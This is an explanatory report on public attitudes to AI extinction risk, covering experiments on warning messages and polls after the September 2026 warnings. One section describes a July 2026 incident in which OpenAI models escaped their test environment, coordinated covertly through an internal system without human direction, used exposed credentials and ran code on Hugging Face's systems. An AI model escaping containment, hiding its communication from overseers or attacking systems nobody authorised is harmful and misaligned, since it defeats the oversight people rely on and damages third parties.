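In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Derek Parfit's guess that most people don't see human extinction as uniquely bad. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people. The larger one kills another 1.6 billion and also prevents any future generations from being born. People consider extinction uniquely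 bad if they think the difference between 80 and 100 percent dying is worse than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying.

Most people did not. Schubert and colleagues also gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the question, and the share who considered extinction uniquely bad varied widely:

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
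| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst, and the percentages cover only those participants. In the American sample, the difference between the sterility and standard versions could be due to chance.

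Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect the distant future. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras and think more about the species. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad. But about half of the British participants still disagreed after being reminded about the long term. Some may have considered future generations and decided that people who never exist lose nothing, a view that some philosophers share.

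The utopia version had the largest effect, but besides describing a better future, it included a statement that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the standard version did not mention. Even so, the result suggests that accelerationists who persuade people that a wonderful future is coming may also persuade them that extinction would be a greater loss.

By contrast, among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, about 86 percent of those who answered the standard version considered extinction uniquely bad. People who campaign against extinction may therefore be appealing to a moral judgement that most of their audience doesn't share. The audience can still agree that extinction should be prevented, because killing 8 billion people is terrible whether or not extinction is uniquely bad.

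### How likely extinction must be to come first

Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely human extinction was in the next 100 years or this century. They also asked how likely it would have to be before governments and society should make preventing it their highest priority.

| Median answer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
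| Chance needed for top priority | 30% | 40% |

The differences between the countries could be due to chance. In both, most people said the chance of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate before they would rank preventing it above everything else. A 5 percent chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, so many specialists would set the threshold far lower. But a person can want governments to spend heavily on a risk without making it the top priority. The median American participant wanted 11 percent of the world's income to go to reducing the risk of extinction, and thought only 2 percent was spent that way.

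Answers also depended on how the question was asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked the same Americans directly, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. Yet 71 percent had said that the chance of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate before it should be given that priority. At least a third of the sample must have contradicted themselves. When another 251 Americans had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. The rankings varied so much that many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

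Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, they began by asking half of the 1,000 American participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to deserve top priority. This comparison was meant to make the scale of extinction more obvious. It lowered the median probability at which people thought preventing extinction should take top priority from 20 to 9.5 percent. But these participants were no more willing than the others to put preventing extinction ahead of issues such as healthcare and education.

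In the second experiment, with 568 Americans, half took a 10- to 15-minute course on multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value. Their priorities didn't change either, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the control group. Learning to reason about small probabilities may have made them less alarmed.

There is some reason to doubt Coleman and colleagues' suggestion that people's priorities are relatively fixed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issues) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the control group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. The two groups had answered somewhat different questions beforehand, so the context may have mattered more than either lesson did.

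In the first American survey, 92 percent said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, so hopelessness doesn't explain why extinction ranks so low. In a later survey, people rated governments' power to reduce the risk at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and ordinary citizens' power at only 3.0. In Witte's terms, they believed that government action would work but had much less confidence in their own. These surveys all ran between July 2022 and March 2024, so they can't show whether more capable AI has since changed people's estimates or priorities.

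## Experiments with warnings that AI could cause extinction

In 2023 two public statements brought the idea that AI could destroy humanity into the headlines. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They also asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization. In May the Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares list the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible.

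In Rethink Priorities' first survey on the Center for AI Safety's statement, 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a second survey, in which the research group asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said that other problems mattered more, 23 percent that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22 percent that it wasn't a threat yet. Only 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, which the center had presumably included to show how serious the danger was.

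### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics complained that warnings about extinction were drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

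*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. First, the talk would have to cause something else, such as more investment in AI or more influence for technology executives. Second, that would have to draw attention away from present harms. Either step could fail. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment boom more simply, and it may also have caused the fear of extinction. Companies that receive more investment may still address present harms, because those harms can damage their brands. The objection is more plausible for executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but it is unclear whether they owe their prominence to warnings about extinction.

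People who make this objection may mean that the public could stop worrying about biased software, or that institutions could stop funding work on it. An experiment on ordinary readers can test only the claim about the public.

### What catastrophic headlines changed

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each, on a single topic, which was existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The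 New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read about existential risks than in the control group.

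| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects existed, three or four would typically look real at the usual 5 percent level, so the researchers also adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the changes of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were statistically significant. The average would rise by 0.25 if a quarter of the readers moved up by one point and the rest didn't move.

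The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. It may be a contrast effect, since a biased hiring program could seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the larger June study found no fall, and its margin of error makes a real drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Over five headlines, fear of extinction doesn't seem to reduce other worries about AI.

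Participants in the June study also thought existential catastrophe less likely than either immediate harms or benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents this as greater worry about the present, which slightly overstates the finding, because people can worry a great deal about something they think unlikely. Participants rated the impact of all three about equally. That is odd if one outcome is human extinction, but a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to rate extinction as thousands of times worse than a wave of job losses.

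The headlines about benefits were the closest the study came to testing an optimistic story like the accelerationists'. Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on distraction and gives no estimate of how these headlines affected people's fears. It also gives no result for a petition on responsible AI that some participants could sign, so the study provides far more evidence about belief than about action.

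### What the headline experiments leave open

It is easier for a person to worry about two things at once than for an institution to fund both. A legislative committee that holds only one hearing on AI in a month has to choose a subject, and so does an editor with one space on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how warnings of extinction affect funding, regulators' attention and whose expertise counts.

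Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, said when the study appeared that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the institutional version of the argument had failed too. He pointed to President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an early example of how people worried about catastrophe and people worried about bias had helped each other politically, though they generally refused to work together. This evidence is informal, and one order can't settle the matter, but the order does show that the two causes need not compete.

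The experiments also can't show what years of coverage do, and nobody asked the participants to give up anything for either concern.

### A contest between eighteen messages

To find out which warnings would get people to act, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate everything as important.

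A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero. Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording mattered less. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, ranking last or second-last in most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This is good evidence that people find warnings about jobs more compelling than warnings about extinction, but weaker evidence about what they would do. Suppose 2 people in 100 would sign a petition on AI without reading any message, 8 would sign after a warning about extinction, and 12 would sign after one about jobs. The extinction warning would do worse than the jobs warning, even though it quadrupled the number of signatures. A campaign with room for one message should choose jobs, but the contest didn't include a group that read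 no message, so it can't show that warnings about extinction are ineffective.

People are also unreliable judges of what will move them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. They thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the winning theme, might therefore lead more people to take classes than to write to Congress.

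Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. Of the other two, one works for the campaign agency Blue State and one for a think tank. They have a professional interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious motive to play down the risk of extinction, since they take it seriously and say early warnings moved them to act.

The claim that extinction warnings have produced no mass mobilisation dates from November 2025, so it doesn't cover 2026. It is based partly on internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statements, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Search data are a crude measure, because someone alarmed by the Center for AI Safety's statement might have searched for "AI risk" or phoned a senator instead.

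### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages do badly. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, so they cling to their existing view of the world and push the reminder away. A message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might get attention and then provoke this reaction. However, Many Labs 4, in which many laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, did not find the expected effect. The theory also fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because people who read about existential risk took it a little more seriously.

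The second barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose the length of the longest task an AI system can complete starts at one hour and doubles every four months. After four months it is two hours. Someone who expects another hour every four months will predict seven hours after two years, but six doublings give 64. A scenario such as *AI 2027* depends on this kind of growth, so readers who expect steady growth may find it absurd. This bias could explain why people think the danger is far off, but not why they would ignore it once they believed it was close.

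The third barrier is a lack of personal relevance. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. A parent can imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation is the most convincing of the three, and it is consistent with the contest, which the familiar dangers won.

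But the contest didn't measure fear of death, intuitions about growth or personal relevance, so its results can't establish that any of these was a cause. Trippenbach and colleagues infer these causes from research on other subjects. A simpler explanation is that many people doubt AI will kill everyone, and people seldom act on a danger they don't believe in. The answers Rethink Priorities collected fit this explanation fairly well, since the main reasons people gave were that AI wouldn't cause extinction, that it wasn't a threat yet, or that something else mattered more.

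### Fear, hope and single victims

To test the effect of a warning's tone, a master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. A frightening article covered only the dangers, a hopeful one emphasised efforts to reduce them, and a mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. In this group, 9 percent of people gave existential risk the highest rating, 7 out of 7, compared with 2 percent in the control group. The frightening article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, though its lead over the others could be due to chance. These readers were also more likely to think regulation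 would work and found the article more credible.

This is close to what Witte's model predicts, since the hopeful article gave people more reason to believe in the remedy. It also suggests that the best tone depends on what a campaign asks for. A pause makes sense mainly to people who are very frightened, while a regulator can appeal to people with milder worries. But the student wrote only one article of each kind, so something other than tone might explain the results. The student also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

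In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one danger from AI, such as biased facial recognition or a harmful chatbot. Some versions followed one victim, and others described the scale of the problem in statistics. Both kinds raised concern, but stories about one person raised it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, an event that hadn't happened. Writers can evidently make a future danger vivid by describing what it does to one person, and this might work for extinction too, even though it would affect everyone.

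### Newcomers at the Harvard talk

The Harvard audience described earlier gives some idea of whom a longer argument persuades. Before Soares spoke, people who knew the subject well and people who didn't gave similar estimates of the risk. Afterwards, the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, and none lowered theirs. The 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by an average of 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but that group is too small to prove anything.

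Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to judge the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. Experts may also have heard Soares's case before. The newcomers became both more worried and more confident in their answers, although an hour of discussion is little basis for confidence about humanity's future.

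Strong agreement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority also rose, from 73 to 85 percent. But this audience was unusual even for Harvard, since 93 percent agreed, strongly or not, before the talk, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates who were asked about the same sentence in a 2024 survey. Two years of progress in AI may explain part of that gap, and self-selection may explain much of the rest.

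### Executives, a real incident and films

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, to support its case for worrying about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

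For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and deceived people. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that the July groups had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible. The participants began to mention *2001*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the firm admitted in the new script that the subject sounded like science fiction.

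That admission was one of several changes between the two rounds, and different people took part, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. Engagious also doesn't give the number of participants. The finding is still plausible, because if disbelief is what holds people back, a real event should persuade them more than another prediction, whoever makes it.

Participants in both rounds supported specific measures, such as government tests of AI systems and a switch to shut them down in a crisis. In July they did so whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for such rules without convincing people that AI could cause extinction. Some conservative men worried that American rules wouldn't bind China, but most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

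Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which did badly. Participants doubted its promises of longer lives, plentiful food and rapid economic growth, and did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. This is only weak evidence that accelerationist messages fail to persuade, because Engagious wrote the script as the opposition to its own case for safety rules, and an enthusiast might have written a better one.

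There is even less evidence on films. *The AI Doc*, a Focus Features documentary about a father-to-be trying to make sense of AI, came out in March 2026. No published study seems to have surveyed its viewers before and after they saw it, as researchers did with *The Day After*.

### A British trial of willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran the experiment most directly concerned with action. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, described a "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their willingness to act on it. The lab planned to give people material on different harms and measure whether they intended to act and whether they actually took steps such as signing a petition.

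*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the main results. In March 2026 the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index probably sets the highest-scoring harm at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the essay doesn't break down the signatures by harm.

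The essay is a second-hand account and not always careful. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction has no hero or victim to root for, which isn't among their three barriers. It also reports that the Seismic Foundation found concern about losing control of AI had dropped from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues describe such concern as steady at around 60 percent. Still, extinction finished last in both the American contest and the British trial, and the result is more credible because they used different methods.

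The two differ on jobs, which ranked first in America but well below environmental damage in Britain. The American comparison didn't include an environmental theme, which might have ranked above jobs there too. Or Americans may have more reason to fear for their jobs.

The harm that worries people most may not be the one they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that the lab found the most concern about AI-enabled warfare, and infers that warfare is the issue most likely to cause protests. But environmental damage came first on the lab's index of willingness to act.

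### The evidence by outcome

No experiment on AI warnings has properly tested salience. The table therefore uses the closest test, in which Coleman and colleagues asked people to compare extinction from any cause with the death of a city.

| Outcome | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Headlines | AI's rated capability to cause catastrophe rose by about a quarter of a point out of 5 |
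| Concern | Harvard talk | Average estimate of the risk rose by 6 percentage points |
| Salience | Comparison with a city | Extinction rose no higher against issues such as healthcare |
| Policy support | Frightening and hopeful articles | Both raised support for a regulator; the frightening one did most for a pause |
| Action | Contest of 18 messages | Extinction came last of six themes |
| Action | British trial | Extinction came last, at 14 on an index topped by environmental damage at 100 |

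The first four rows compare people who received a message with people who didn't, or with their own earlier answers, while the last two compare one message with another. Extinction warnings could therefore increase action somewhat and still rank last in both of those final comparisons. The experiments also provide little evidence about more demanding action, such as donating money or changing a vote.

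### Why concern can rise without action

People act on a warning only if they believe the danger is real, think some action would help, and have a chance to take it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are concerned about AI, 20 percent of them think a petition could help, and half of that group sign when asked. The petition gets 50 signatures. Now suppose a frightening message raises the number of concerned people to 600 but makes the problem look so large that only 15 percent of them think a petition could help. If half of those 90 people sign, the petition gets 45 signatures. A survey of concern would show an increase, even though the message reduced the number of signatures.

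If the same message had also described a law that could work, and a quarter of the 600 had believed it, the petition would have had 75 signatures. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is in getting people to believe this. Respondents thought that governments had a good deal of power to reduce the risk of extinction, but that ordinary citizens had much less.

Researchers don't seem to have directly tested the effects of fatalism about AI. An experiment could give everyone the same warning, tell half of them that nobody can stop the technology and the other half that a treaty could, and then ask them all to sign a petition. A difference in signatures larger than chance would show fatalism's effect on people's willingness to sign. The best evidence so far is indirect. The hopeful article persuaded people that regulation would work, and it raised support for regulation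 at least as much as the frightening one did.

In the British trial, according to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People are usually angry at someone. A family whose electricity bill goes up can blame the company that built the data centre, but it is harder to be angry about a possible accident involving a machine that nobody has built. The link between anger and action is only a correlation, because the lab assigned people to harms and not to emotions, and people who already campaign against AI companies may be angrier to begin with.

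The essay also contrasts a protest against extinction risk in London in February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison isn't quite fair, since marching takes much more time than signing a petition. But unlike the marchers, the petitioners had a specific target, a single local project that their signatures could realistically defeat.

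Campaigners who warn that AI could cause extinction sometimes don't need a large audience. According to the essay, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures by talking about extinction. Members of parliament can propose an amendment or question a minister, so they feel much less helpless than voters who hear the same warning.

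## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and what the public did

In September 2026 several people who build AI warned that it might soon kill everyone. Unlike the messages in the experiments, these warnings reached people through the news, along with replies from critics and the president. The polls, which began within a week, are therefore closer to real life than the experiments, but they are much worse at isolating a cause.

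### From the Hugging Face break-in to the White House accord

The sequence began in July with an accident at OpenAI, which was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, describes how the models turned an internal system for distributing software into a message board, where they shared technical information without human direction. They found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face and combined them with flaws in that company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told the public two days later.

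People in the AI industry and in Congress were already arguing about a slowdown before the best-known warnings. At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking for international coordination to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

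On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on the social network X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts, but the number of views doesn't show how many people saw them, since one person can account for several. Coxon told the news site Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what the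 company would do as the pressure grew.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him up the next day. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, as quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. His estimate is a personal judgement about future systems, and he called the risk from existing models low. But he said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one.

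On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to learn much from. Trying to make them safe then, he wrote, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face break-in a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure within 6 to 12 months.

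Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that the governments of those countries then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

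On 11 September, President Trump said that he had no concerns about extinction and was more worried about failing to "win AI". Three days later he called the risk a hoax. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, sided with the people giving the warnings. She said that if the builders of the technology were clear about the risk, Europe should be too.

Trump still signed an accord with the leaders of six companies at the White House on 29 September. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*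 (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The accord leaves open whether the steps will later become law.

These steps are much weaker than what Amodei had asked for. An auditor who checks a company's controls doesn't slow its research, and some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. Earlier the same day, Trump had said he would never stifle the technology's growth. Still, NEPM describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, so public opinion seems to have mattered to the participants. It is harder to tell which fears mattered, because the executives also agreed to support local schools or cut energy costs near their data centres, commitments unrelated to extinction.

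### One poll, three possible headlines

From 13 to 15 September the London polling firm Public First (not the American campaign network of the same name) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results. Of 2,064 people, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. A journalist could accurately report that 17 percent of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, that 37 percent see at least a significant risk, or that 63 percent see at least a moderate one. Common Dreams led with the largest figure, which depends most on the vague word "moderate". One person might use it for a 1 percent chance of extinction and another for a 30 percent chance.

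Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found an even higher total, 73 percent, by asking about concern instead of likelihood. The question was whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easy to agree with. Some respondents may also have been thinking of people misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. The extinction warnings from Anthropic's researchers were mostly about AI acting on its own.

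Surveys that ask how likely the danger is also give different results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought in early June that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a Yahoo News/YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 percent of adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Belief in the danger probably didn't halve in those eight months, since other measures of worry rose. The surveys covered different populations, and "destroy humanity" can mean ruining society as well as killing everyone.

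The table sets these questions beside some broader ones.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
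| CBS News | Published 18 September | US adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 US adults | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | US adults | How serious AI's risks are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

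Support for slowing AI also depends on the options that polls offer. In the Politico poll, 48 percent of Americans favoured a pause and 31 percent favoured carrying on. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over carrying on would probably accept a slowdown instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that Americans want to slow AI without stopping it.

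Respondents in the other five countries in the Politico poll gave similar answers. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55 and 65 percent in each country saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. On average, 12 percent thought destruction almost certain, somewhat fewer than in the United States. Support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, so Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* slightly overstates it by saying that a majority of adults in these countries want one. With a margin of error of about 2 points, even the British figure could be just under half.

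Talk of a race seems to have persuaded fewer people than politicians might expect, though the wording of poll questions matters here too. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 percent said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, but hardly anyone opposes safety and responsibility. Politico asked more directly whether people would accept their own country falling behind. According to Clubic, the French were almost evenly split, with 43 percent willing and 40 percent unwilling. About 53 percent of Britons and Canadians were willing.

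### Whether the warnings raised concern

SmarterArticles says that the September week changed poll results, and cites Politico's 63 percent. But it doesn't compare that figure with earlier answers to the same question, so it doesn't show how much of the 63 percent was new. Polls that repeated the same question are a better guide, and they suggest that most of the worry predated the warnings.

Reuters/Ipsos polls found that the share of Americans who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the firms first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance.

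Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In April 2025, 44 percent expected more harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). By September 2026 the figure was 53 percent, but Quinnipiac describes this as little changed since March 2026, so most of the increase came before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) had also found that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by mid-2026.

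None of these repeated questions was about extinction. The warnings could have convinced many people that AI may kill everyone without changing their view of its effect on daily life. YouGov did repeat a question on extinction, but over a much longer period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent.

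Political leadership may explain part of this, because people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. Trump calls the danger a hoax and treats AI as a contest with China, while Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. But three years passed between the two surveys, and liberals may equally have been reacting to job losses, AI companies' close ties to Trump, or the technology itself.

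The size of the divide depends on the question. The last row of this table comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and groups people by party. The Politico rows group them by 2024 vote, and the remaining row groups them by ideology.

| Answer | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
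| At least a moderate risk that it will (Politico) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Trump's voters were as likely as their opponents to give the most extreme answer. The parties differ more over whether AI is a serious problem in general, and that question may be closer to whether the government should act.

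The latest of these polls came out on 30 September, too early to show whether any rise lasted into November. The effect of *The Day After* on how often people thought about nuclear war faded within weeks. AI may stay in people's minds longer, because the film was a single broadcast while AI companies keep producing news. But new warnings or incidents in October would make it harder to tell whether the September warnings had a lasting effect.

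### Why the warnings can't be separated from the incidents

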